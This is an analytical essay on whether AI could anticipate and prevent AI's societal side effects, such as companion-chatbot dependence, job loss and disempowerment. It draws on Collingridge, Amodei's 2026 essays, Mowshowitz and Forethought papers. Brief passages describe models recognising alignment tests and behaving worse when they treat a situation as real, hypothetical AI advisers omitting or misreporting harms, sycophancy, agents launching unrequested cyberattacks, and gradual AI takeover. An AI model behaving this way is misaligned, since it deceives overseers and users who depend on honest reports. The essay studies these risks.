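# Using AI to foresee and prevent the social side effects of AI

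## What the side effects of AI are and why they are hard to foresee

A societal side effect of artificial intelligence (AI) is a harm to people or institutions that follows from ordinary, permitted use of the technology, even when nobody intends harm and the software works properly. Examples include emotional dependence on chatbots, weakening professional skills, job loss, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in those areas. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said he hoped that AI itself, once people can trust it, could anticipate and prevent such problems. Foresight means identifying a harm before it is widespread, by forecasting, simulation, listing possible harms or finding early signs in data. Prevention means changing a model, a product, a policy or a habit so that the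 harm does not occur or stays small.

Side effects differ from the dangers that usually dominate discussions of AI safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places effects on jobs and human autonomy in the last group. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) had already argued that such harms need their own category, which it called structural. Its example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as their builders intended, but their interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on the war and widen it. The paper also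 suggests a rough test, which is to ask whether the danger would shrink if one person behaved better. Stopping a criminal reduces misuse, and a more careful engineer reduces accidents, but a structural risk stays about the same whichever individual changes course.

Aligned AI is AI that reliably does what its developers or users intend. Some definitions are broader. The safety report, in a passage that ASIS International quotes, describes misaligned systems as having goals that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". If a system counts as aligned only when it serves society as a whole, many side effects are misalignment by definition, which mostly settles whether aligned AI could cause them. Under the narrower definition, aligned AI clearly could cause these side effects.

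Suppose, for example, that a company builds a companion chatbot that answers at any hour, keeps a record of what the user typed last week and never sounds impatient. The company and its users both want these features, and many users feel better for using the app. But some start spending evenings on it instead of with friends, and after a year they have fewer friends. An engineer checking for bugs or a moderator checking for abuse would find nothing wrong. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, companion apps have tens of millions of users, and studies have found that some of these apps may foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. The evidence is still at an early stage.

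The line between technical defects and social side effects is sometimes blurred. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise a user more than the facts warrant, can look like a technical defect, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists it among the problems of specifying how a model should behave. But the harm it describes, models reinforcing users' harmful beliefs, can arise in ordinary conversations.

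### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty in preventing harms of this kind. To avoid a technology's bad consequences, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. Collingridge claimed that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

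Collingridge used the car as an example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could have anticipated air pollution, leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Today everyone can see those effects, but change is hard because altering the car also means altering the many other technologies that have grown up around it. Collingridge called this process entrenchment.

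Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he focused on making decisions easy to correct. Under ignorance, he considered a decision good if its mistakes would come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but skip most of this advice, which includes keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and relying less on experts whose work serves large organisations. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and a developer deciding how much to spend on it needs some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated what monitoring exhaust fumes was worth. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those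 of the petrol car in 1908. If he is right, even a modest improvement in forecasting is useful, because it shows people where flexibility is worth paying for.

The dilemma is also much worse for some harms than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the environmental law professor Edward Parson, compares several decades of cases. Industrial democracies did well when the harm travelled through known flows of material or energy, such as factory smoke, whose chemistry stays the same when a new factory is built. They also did well with civil aviation, where less was known but a limited number of competent organisations could add many layers of precaution. They struggled when the harm depended on how people responded to a technology, as with smartphones and adolescent social life, and when the technology itself was hard to define. Parson counts AI among these loosely defined technologies.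 Companion chatbots have both problems, because their effects depend on what lonely people do with them and the word "chatbot" covers homework helpers as well as simulated partners. Controlling their use would mean monitoring private behaviour, which raises questions of personal liberty.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei uses the dilemma to explain Anthropic's record on regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company could see that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon or act autonomously against people, but not what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency rules, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that later laws could draw on the evidence.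 Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify mandatory testing and giving the government power to block a model's release.

That power would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, but no societal side effects. For job loss, Amodei proposes better measurement, incentives for employers to keep staff and, if necessary, long-term income support. So even on his account, the case for binding control of the technology has developed first for the most dramatic dangers.

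Bengio and colleagues, in the safety report, describe much the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly. Acting early can lock in measures that do not work, and delay can leave society exposed. AI adds speed to the problem Collingridge described. A chatbot is in one respect easier to correct than a car, because its developer can send an update to every user at once. But the users' attachment and the company's income from that attachment can form within months and become entrenched.

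### How far ahead anticipation can reach

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) accepts much of the case against prediction but still thinks anticipation can be done well. He recalls that writers on the early internet wrongly expected online echo chambers to trap everybody, and that after capable language models appeared, others wrongly expected synthetic content to destroy democratic institutions on its own. Lazar thinks they inferred the outcome from the technology alone and left out the institutions and people that would deal with it.

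Lazar's remedy is to make projections conditional. He asks which hazards and opportunities would arise, given present institutions, if today's systems gained some plausible new capability. For example, AI agents, which carry out long tasks without direct supervision, might stall for years or soon match a competent office worker. Without knowing which, Lazar can still say that if capable agents arrive in an economy of large platform companies, they will tend to concentrate power further, and designers can act on that now. This reasoning works within what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. Beyond it there are too many possibilities, and nobody can redesign a purely hypothetical system.

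Lazar thinks trying to foresee AI's effects is worthwhile when progress is rapid, discoveries reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can influence those outcomes in advance. He admits that the point about quick deployment is contested, because new technologies often take a long time to spread through an economy. But he notes that by 2010 a research advance in predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months.

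Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works is the case of algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning in decisions would disadvantage minorities, and they proposed corrections. Lazar credits them with keeping the harm so far milder than their own literature might have led people to fear. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without their work. Any claim that AI has prevented a side effect will be hard to check for the same reason.

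It is harder to say whether the method extends to AI that rapidly transforms every sector of society. Lazar believes it does because he thinks such AI will probably resemble current systems, today's leading companies will probably build it, and the world it enters will look broadly like the present one. The last assumption seems the weakest. Side effects are themselves changes in society, and if enough of them build up before such AI arrives, the world it enters will no longer look like the present one. Lazar argues more convincingly that a superintelligence could be safe and aligned and still damage democracy. Citizens who hand their problems to it give up control over their common life, and in time they may lose the ability to solve those problems themselves.

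### From foresight to prevention

Lazar's method produces a list of hazards without probabilities, which is only an early step in preventing harm. Someone has to imagine the harm, estimate how likely it is, detect it when it begins, choose a response and carry it out. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a similar cycle of assessing the risks and possible responses, implementing some of those responses, and measuring the results before starting again. They call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to keep this cycle going.

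AI could plausibly make the early steps much faster. For the companion app, a language model could list hundreds of possible harms in minutes, including harms to kinds of users the design team has never met. Forecasting systems could roughly estimate how likely each harm is. Classifiers, models that assign items to categories, could search for signs of growing dependence in more conversations than any team could read. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and whether the company may examine private conversations.

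Detecting side effects also requires establishing what caused them, and more computing power does not remove that difficulty. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's causal role is often far more indirect and diffuse than that of, say, smoking. A lonely person who uses a companion app heavily may have been lonely before they started. Telling cause from effect takes something like an experiment, and Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore document, call for real-world trials of mental-health effects, modelled on clinical trials, with a gradual rollout. AI can analyse the results of a trial faster, but it cannot shorten the time needed to observe changes in people's social lives.

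Choosing a response means weighing one user's comfort against another's isolation, and often against revenue. AI can draft the options and estimate their drawbacks, but someone with the authority to decide has to take responsibility for the choice. Carrying it out can take even longer. Bernardi and colleagues observe that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They blame such delays on a lack of shared awareness, weak institutions and poor coordination between countries.

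Even within one company, knowing about a danger may not prevent harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car's sensors detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Better foresight would have changed little in this case. It is more likely to help when a single developer can see the problem, owns the product and has a reason to fix it.

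### Changing the AI or adapting society

People can reduce the harm from AI by changing the AI system or by changing the society around it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events in which developers create a capability, it spreads, people use it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Capability modification acts on the first two steps, for example when a company trains the model differently or releases it in stages. Societal adaptation takes the available AI as given and acts on the later steps. It can make a harmful use less likely (avoidance), keep the use from causing harm (defence) or limit what follows once harm has occurred (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues compare the two approaches to climate policy, where cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world are separate tasks.

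For the companion app, capability modification might mean training the model to encourage contact with other people. Avoidance might mean an age limit, defence might mean teaching teenagers how such apps hold their attention, and remedy might mean local services for people who have already withdrawn. For job loss, the remedy might be compensation, which could in principle exceed the lost wages but would not restore whatever else the job provided.

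Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation because, as costs fall, more developers can build a given AI system, and no regulator can supervise them all. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Side effects raise a similar problem. If one company makes its AI companion less absorbing, users who preferred the old version can switch to another. Adaptation does not require every developer to cooperate, but it does require schools, health services and governments to act, and they tend to move more slowly than software companies.

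In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate pillar of the Singapore research agenda, beside risk assessment, development and control, citing the growth in misuse and malfunction incidents. They give less space to harm from products that work as intended, and cover it mainly under mental health and consumer protection, where their proposals include monitoring to identify users who may be vulnerable.

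## Amodei's 2026 proposal: make AI safe first, then use it against its side effects

The hope that AI could prevent its own side effects comes from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers of "powerful AI". He uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. To sort the dangers, he asks readers to imagine a national security adviser assessing a country of 50 million such geniuses that appears in about 2027.

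The adviser would have five worries. The country might be hostile and overpower everyone else. Terrorists might hire its citizens to help cause mass destruction. A dictator or a company might control the country and use it to seize power. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands. Finally, its new technology might change the world so quickly that the changes do damage, which Amodei calls indirect effects. Most of the essay is about the first four, the primary risks. Amodei counts job loss among these, although it is also a social side effect.

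### The hope and its three conditions

Amodei opens his section on indirect effects by supposing that people have addressed all the risks he discussed earlier and that AI is delivering a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. He describes the section as a catch-all for unknown unknowns, so he offers examples rather than a full list.

One example is rapid progress in biology. Medicine might greatly lengthen human life, or let people increase their intelligence and radically alter their bodies. Amodei would welcome these changes if people made them responsibly, but he worries that attempts to make humans smarter could also make them less stable or more power-seeking. He also finds some of the risks of digital copies of human minds unsettling.

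Another of Amodei's examples is much closer to the companion chatbot. Even without a hostile system or an oppressive state, AI could change daily life in unhealthy ways through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions". Amodei sees early hints of this in concerns about AI psychosis (delusional thinking linked to chatbot use), suicides, and romantic relationships with AI. More powerful systems might invent a religion and convert millions, or leave most people more or less addicted to AI. An AI might also watch somebody's every move and tell them what to do and say. That person could have a good life by most measures, but without freedom or any pride of accomplishment.

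Amodei's last example is the loss of purpose in a world where AI does everything better than people. He thinks people can find meaning in projects they love without being the best at them, but society would have to stop tying self-worth to economic output and may handle that change badly.

In a two-sentence answer, Amodei says he hopes people can use AI itself "to anticipate and prevent these problems", provided that they trust powerful AI not to kill them, it is not the tool of an oppressive government, and it is genuinely working on their behalf. He adds that success is not guaranteed and that these problems need as much care as the other risks.

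Amodei has a similar hope about work. He proposes better data on job loss, steering client companies towards doing more with the same staff, reassigning employees instead of dismissing them, philanthropy, and progressive taxes. He sees these as ways to gain time, because he expects that AI will eventually be able to do everything. By then, he hopes, AI can help people "restructure markets in ways that work for everyone". He attaches no explicit conditions to this hope, although they seem more necessary here, because restructuring markets means deciding who gets what, while an AI that warns of a problem leaves the decision to whoever hears the warning.

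### Whether the conditions are necessary

The three conditions only partly match the four primary risks. Being able to trust AI not to kill people addresses the risk of a hostile system. Keeping AI away from an oppressive government addresses one way of seizing power, but Amodei also warns that AI companies could use their products to brainwash users. The requirement that AI work on people's behalf may be meant to cover that case. None of the conditions mentions mass unemployment or terrorists with access to AI.

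These gaps are defensible if the conditions describe only the AI that gives the advice. A reliable model could warn about loneliness even while someone misused a different model to design a virus. The gaps matter more for the society that has to act on the warning, because a government coping with an engineered epidemic or millions of newly unemployed people will have little attention left for companion apps, even if the forecast is good.

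The conditions are necessary for handing decisions to AI, but people can get useful help from it with much less. If the makers of the companion app ask a model for 200 ways the app might harm users, they can read the list and throw out the bad ideas. They don't need proof that the model is safe in every other situation. But they need to trust the AI a great deal if they let it monitor every conversation and change the app on its own, for reasons nobody can follow.

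The same is true of the condition about governments. An oppressive government could use AI to notice that teenagers were becoming isolated, and some teenagers would benefit. But the government would also choose which harms to look for, and it might treat dissent as one of them.

Trust poses a further difficulty, because people can trust a system that does not deserve it. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, could recognise some of its pre-release alignment tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it treated a situation as real, its behaviour became more misaligned. Amodei concludes that pre-release testing becomes much less certain if models can behave well just for the test. Amodei's hope depends on trust based on good evidence, which is hardest to get for the most capable systems.

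### Whether the conditions are sufficient

The plausibility of Amodei's hope depends heavily on how strictly one reads "genuinely working on our behalf". In the same section, he writes that models should aim at what is good for their users over the long run, as thoughtful people would judge it. An AI that met this standard would not addict its users or direct their every move. On this strict reading, the hope is almost true by definition for his example of unhealthy changes to daily life, as with the broader definitions of aligned AI. The hard part would be building such an AI and getting companies to sell it.

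On a looser reading, AI works on people's behalf if it honestly does what its users ask. This is easier to achieve, but many side effects could still occur. Such an AI may fail to predict how millions of people will respond to a new product. Users' interests may also conflict. For example, if a teenager wants a companion that is available all night and the parents want the teenager to sleep, an AI that serves both has no obvious way to choose between them. A company that earns money from its users' attachment may ignore an accurate warning from the AI.

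Loss of purpose is a problem even on the strict reading, because a perfectly loyal AI that did everything well would make people wonder what they are for. If they asked the AI to work out the answer, they would be handing over one more thing they used to do themselves.

Somebody also has to judge whether an AI is working on the public's behalf. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Responding to a later essay by Amodei, Karpf agrees that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. His objection also applies to the hope Amodei expressed in January, because if one company trains the AI, writes down its values and certifies that it serves the public, that company is judging its own product.

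### The method behind the hope

Amodei's main tool for addressing indirect effects is Claude's constitution, a document of values and principles. Anthropic uses it in training, with the aim that Claude almost always follows it. Amodei wants Anthropic to improve the constitution beyond what is needed to stop Claude from acting against people. Fortune (2026) found it telling how often he credits the constitution with reducing risks, from bioterrorism to loss of control, since it also sets Anthropic's product apart from its competitors'.

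Despite the commercial motive, a constitution could well stop a model from flattering a lonely user or discouraging them from seeing friends. But it works on the model's own conduct, and some side effects, such as the loss of friends among companion app users, only show up across many conversations. Better values in one company's model would also do little about a badly run programme of human enhancement.

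Amodei describes more suitable tools elsewhere in the essay, for different risks. To guard against hostile AI, he wants companies to monitor their models in live use and publish the problems they find. For job loss, he points to Anthropic's Economic Index, which shows almost in real time how people use Claude, by industry, task and location, and whether they hand over a task entirely or work on it with the model. A similar index of emotional dependence would be a direct way to detect that side effect early. Amodei does not make this connection or say who would have to act on the results.

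### Whether work on side effects can wait

Amodei's hope of using AI against its side effects implies an order, because AI has to become trustworthy before it can help. But he never says outright that work on side effects must wait, and in his conclusion he writes that humanity has to deal with all the risks at once. He does begin several sections by supposing that people have solved the problems in the earlier ones, though that may only be a way of taking one subject at a time.

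One argument for this order is that some losses are permanent. Society could probably recover from ten years of unhealthy chatbots, but not from extinction, and perhaps not from a dictatorship that AI had made impossible to overthrow. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an earlier essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei (2024) wrote that the risks were the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future.

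A better argument is that if people cannot trust an AI, they cannot trust its warnings about side effects. A misaligned system might leave out harms whose remedies would restrict its own use. A system controlled by a government might report that criticism of the government was the main threat to mental health. A model rewarded in training for keeping customers might rate their dependence as satisfaction. In each case, people would feel better protected than they were, which could be worse than having no warning system.

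But several of Amodei's own observations suggest that side effects can make the primary risks harder to solve. He says early signs of unhealthy attachment to AI are already here. He also uses AI psychosis and "AI girlfriends" as evidence that current models have a powerful psychological influence, which a ruler could one day exploit for propaganda. If so, people who are dependent on AI are easier targets for someone seizing power, so reducing their dependence now would also reduce a primary risk.

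Job loss could do the same kind of damage. Amodei warns that unemployment and concentrated wealth may force society to face the other dangers amid "public anger and perhaps even civil unrest". He also thinks democracy depends on the economy needing ordinary people's work, and that citizens may lose their influence if it no longer does. He worries that this loss of influence is already starting. Citizens without influence would find it hard to make a government or a company keep AI working on their behalf, so job loss could remove one of the conditions for using AI against its side effects.

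It is less clear that public anger would be harmful overall. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that a public backlash had helped make policymakers unusually open to acting on AI. He called public concern a form of democratic accountability, though he still feared it could descend into "formless anger and violence". So visible side effects might speed up work on the primary risks as well as obstruct it. His January warning shows that the risks interact, but the effect on that work probably depends on whether politicians offer angry people something that would help them.

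The argument about untrustworthy warnings is strong, but it applies more to harms the AI leaves out than to false alarms. If an AI raises a false alarm about the companion app, researchers can spend some time looking at the data and dismiss it. They cannot check an omitted harm that they do not know about. Asking several models would help only somewhat. Amodei points out, in a different context, that AI companies use similar training methods, so their systems may fail in the same way. People should therefore use an AI's list of harms to supplement their own search, and should not read a short list as good news. These problems are a reason to delay giving AI authority over products or markets, but not to delay asking it about possible harms.

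Other critics object to how Amodei ranks the risks. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* faults him for placing human survival far above the local environmental damage that data centres cause. Part of this criticism rests on a misreading, because his phrase "tired old hot-button issues" refers to what distracts American policymakers in general, not to data centres. But he does say that data centre water use is not really a problem, so people living near the sites have some reason to feel that he has decided for them how much their concerns matter.

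### Mowshowitz's response

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the essay almost section by section in his newsletter post *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought the essay was good in many ways, but that it was unfair to people more worried than Amodei and that its proposals were too timid. He discussed all three examples of indirect effects but didn't mention the hope that AI could prevent them.

On biology, Mowshowitz says the idea that longer lives would make people unstable or power-seeking sounds like science fiction, where every unnatural gift has to come with a catch. (Amodei had attached this worry to higher intelligence, not to longer life.) Mowshowitz has no doubt that AI will change human life in dozens of unhealthy ways, if people survive long enough to see it, but he expects improvements too. He thinks the loss of purpose is too obvious to count as an unknown. That criticism fairly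 applies to the whole section, because all three examples are problems people have already thought of. They are therefore little evidence of whether AI could find problems that nobody has thought of.

Mowshowitz does not explain why he doesn't discuss the hope, but his other objections suggest that he doubts the world would reach the stage it describes. He argues that a country of geniuses would immediately start building better AI, so people would have no stable period in which to deal with the consequences one by one. He also thinks that AI systems in the economy would gain a growing share of its resources and, in effect, take over. If he is right, people cannot solve the problem of control before the economic one, because AI could take control by being good at business. Whether honest AI advisers could stop this gradual loss of influence is a separate dispute.

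Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the proposed measures on jobs would mostly gain a little time. He writes that redistribution could make everyone materially comfortable but would not protect jobs, and that no distribution of wealth would restore the influence people have because the economy needs them. He considers Claude's constitution the best approach available now, but does not believe it can work on its own as a final strategy. A reader's comment below the post came closer to the January hope. It said that letting a very good Claude work everything out would be a plan of sorts, but that it "feels really authoritarian". None of Amodei's three conditions requires that people have any say in what AI does for them.

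### What Amodei added later in 2026

In his June policy essay, Amodei writes that people who lose their jobs to AI will need purpose as well as income, and that purpose is ultimately more important. He leaves society as a whole to work out how they will find it, and does not repeat the hope that AI could help. Policy can give society more time, for example through wage insurance, which pays workers the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. He remains optimistic because people still devote their lives to chess and mountain climbing, even though machines can do both better.

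In January, Amodei's first example of an indirect effect was rapid biological progress. But by June he was more worried that regulators would slow down new medicines and other technologies that AI makes possible than that they would miss important risks. He suggests that AI could replace some slow experiments by predicting whether a drug is toxic and what dose to give. That is a practical use of AI for foresight, but it would only predict harm to the patient's body, not what would happen to families or pension systems if a drug let people live to 150.

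The June essay is more concrete about AI that works on people's behalf. Amodei proposes that anyone facing government legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. He also writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks on its power. This goes further than the January condition, which covered only oppressive governments.

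In January, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", but by September he had changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Both are primary risks, but extra time is also useful against side effects, and Amodei added that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate about how society should use AI.

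In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete pause. He proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on self-improving AI, and the overall pace of development. He also writes that AI systems, "pointed in the right direction", will probably be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. This means using AI against the primary risks before anyone has solved them. If that is reasonable for cyberattacks, it seems reasonable for the makers of a companion app to ask a model how their product might harm lonely people before AI is fully trustworthy, as long as they check the answers themselves.

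## Two Forethought papers: which problems can wait for aligned AI, and which tools to build early

Amodei never worked out which side effects can safely wait until AI is trustworthy. Forethought, a small research nonprofit, had addressed much of this question in two papers published in March 2025, ten months before his essay. One offers a test for when to defer a problem, meaning leave it unsolved now because more capable, aligned AI will probably solve it later. The other argues that people should build certain protective AI tools early instead of waiting for them to appear. Both papers are mainly about bigger dangers than companion chatbots, but much of their reasoning also applies to side effects.

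### When a problem can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI that can replace human researchers will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human thought and political institutions would speed up much less than technology, leaving people less time to make decisions. To illustrate this, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare it to living through the same century of inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

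They argue against a view common among people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans. On this view, only alignment matters, and there is little point in working on other problems now. The reasoning is that a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while people can use an aligned one to solve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. But they describe several situations where waiting would be a mistake.

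The simplest case is a problem that arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, AI might mass-produce persuasive falsehoods and damage a society's reasoning before it is good enough to help anyone govern such systems. Or a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because that group would control it. Sometimes people can postpone the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would give society time to think about space settlement with AI's help.

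Other problems arrive late, but the best chance to deal with them comes early. One reason is that early decisions set precedents. Governments are now negotiating norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones countries build later. The last significant treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, so a new one agreed in the next few years could still be in force when companies start mining asteroids.

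Time lags are another reason. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. People also need time to learn enough to make good decisions. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may take office long before anyone expects it.

Some agreements are possible only behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing rules before knowing one's own position. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China racing to build superintelligence. A 20% chance of getting all the world's power and resources yields, on average, the same amount as a guaranteed 20%. But the guarantee is worth more to a country that values the first fifth more than the last. Both countries could therefore gain by promising in advance to share the benefits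 and respect each other's sovereignty. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that promise and would be tempted to break an earlier one. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard.

Finally, work done now can change the help that people later get from AI. For example, collecting good data or removing procurement rules that keep civil servants from using the best models can make that help arrive sooner. The standards that developers write today may carry over to much more capable systems, and may affect whether an AI adviser flatters a politician or encourages them to question their own views. Work done now can also affect whether the wider public has access to the best AI or only a few company leaders do.

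Stefan Torges makes a related argument in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. Even if developers aligned each AI system successfully, the systems could still fail to reach a bargain with each other, with catastrophic results. Torges thinks people cannot safely leave this problem to the AI systems, and that developers are in a better position to coordinate beforehand. Side effects can also come from interactions among many systems and people, so aligning each system separately may not prevent them.

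### A worked example with three side effects

Under this test, a problem can wait if the answer to all three of these questions is no. Will the problem arrive before AI that can solve it? Will a good opportunity to deal with it pass before then? Could work now make AI's later help come sooner, be better or reach more people? The example below applies these questions to emotional dependence on chatbots, mass job loss and human enhancement. MacAskill and Moorhouse did not carry out this analysis and might disagree with its conclusions.

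Emotional dependence on AI companions cannot wait for aligned AI, because companion apps are already popular and the AI that is supposed to solve the problem does not exist yet. Companies are also deciding now whether a companion may chat with a 14-year-old at three in the morning or plead with a user who wants to log off, and those choices could soon become hard to change.

Time lags are just as important. To learn how an AI companion affects teenagers' friendships over five years, researchers need to record what those friendships are like at the start, because they can't collect that information afterwards. A superintelligence in 2035 could analyze a 2026 survey extremely well, but people would have to run that survey in 2026.

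The veil of ignorance doesn't help much here, because the companies that profit from attachment already know that they do. The character of the AI's advice matters more, because a user who wonders whether they are too attached to a chatbot may well ask the chatbot, and a flattering model will give a bad answer. The search for the best possible treatment for people who have already withdrawn from others could wait, since AI may soon be much better at this than people are, as with drug discovery. But people who are struggling now still need whatever help exists.

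Mass job loss is a more mixed case. An AI that could replace most office workers would presumably also be good at designing tax systems, so the problem and the help might arrive together. But an employer can start using AI within weeks, while a legislature may need years to pass a new tax and set up a system of payments. So a government that waited for the ideal plan might still be unable to pay anyone long after it had one.

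The veil of ignorance is most useful here. Suppose a worker sees a one-in-five chance of being among the owners of the valuable AI and a four-in-five chance of ending up with nothing. That worker has good reason to support equal shares, just as the two countries have reason to share power. Once the winners are known, they will probably oppose such a rule. Founders and large shareholders of AI companies can already guess which side they will be on, so the opportunity is partly gone. Amodei also worries that citizens will lose influence when the economy no longer needs their work, which is another reason to settle the principle of sharing early. The exact tax rates can wait, because they depend on how many jobs disappear and how much wealth AI creates, and AI advisers may well help set them.

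Human enhancement is the best candidate to leave for aligned AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology for shaping people's preferences to come late and see limited value in preparing for it now, though they would like at least a few people to develop expertise in it. Drugs or implants that raise intelligence would probably need long trials, and by the time they are ready, AI may be much better at predicting their side effects.

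The exception is any change that people cannot or will not undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a religious believer who alters their mind so that they can hardly change their beliefs, then does the same to their children. Better AI advice would come too late for that family, because none of them would want to reverse the change. A temporary ban on permanent changes to preferences, modelled on the proposed pause in interstellar probes, would leave the harder questions open until better advice was available.

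These verdicts depend on guesses about which AI capabilities will arrive first, a kind of prediction Collingridge thought was hopeless. But preparing needlessly is a smaller mistake than waiting too long. If a government prepares for job loss and AI would have solved the problem anyway, it has wasted some money and effort. If it waits and the AI comes late, or serves only its owners, the chance to agree on how to share the gains from AI may be gone. This is a reason to start early on work that takes little money or effort, such as running surveys and drafting laws. People also need to keep enough influence to use AI's help when it comes, and Jan Kulveit and his colleagues challenge the case for waiting on this point.

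### Three groups of protective tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, focus on getting AI's help sooner with existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They recommend tools for judgement, coordination and specific risks. These correspond to seeing a problem, agreeing on what to do and doing it, though they do not insist on this division.

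Tools for judgement include AI forecasters, fact-checkers and systems that help people think about moral questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggests the effect came mainly from the relevant facts the model supplied.

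An AI forecasting tool could estimate whether a new feature would make a companion app's users more isolated, if its predictions are accurate enough. A fact-checking tool could help parents assess a company's claim that its app reduces loneliness. Tools for moral reflection might help with Amodei's example of a person who has a good life because an AI directs everything they do. People would have to decide what is wrong with such a life, and more data would not settle that question.

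Coordination tools are for situations where everyone would be better off with an agreement but nobody wants to act alone. AI companion companies are in this position. Even if they would all accept the same limit on how absorbing their products can be, a company that adopts it alone risks losing users.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how automated negotiation could work. Each party has an AI delegate that learns what the party wants and asks questions when it is unsure. The delegates talk to a neutral AI mediator, which looks for a deal that all sides would like and can use confidential information without passing it on. The delegates then take the proposal back to the people they represent. A company that makes AI companions might privately tell the mediator how much money it would lose by ending late-night notifications for teenagers. If the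 companies reached an agreement, another AI system could inspect their records and report only whether each had kept its promise.

This is still far from possible for important deals. Forethought says the necessary security does not exist yet. No one knows yet how to make a delegate reliably serve a person's deeper interests instead of pleasing them in the short term, which is the same problem as flattery in a companion chatbot. There is also a mathematical constraint. If the mediator can find many of the deals that would benefit both sides, one side will sometimes gain by misleading it. For example, a companion chatbot company could exaggerate its losses to get an easier limit. Forethought recommends starting with small matters, such as office temperature.

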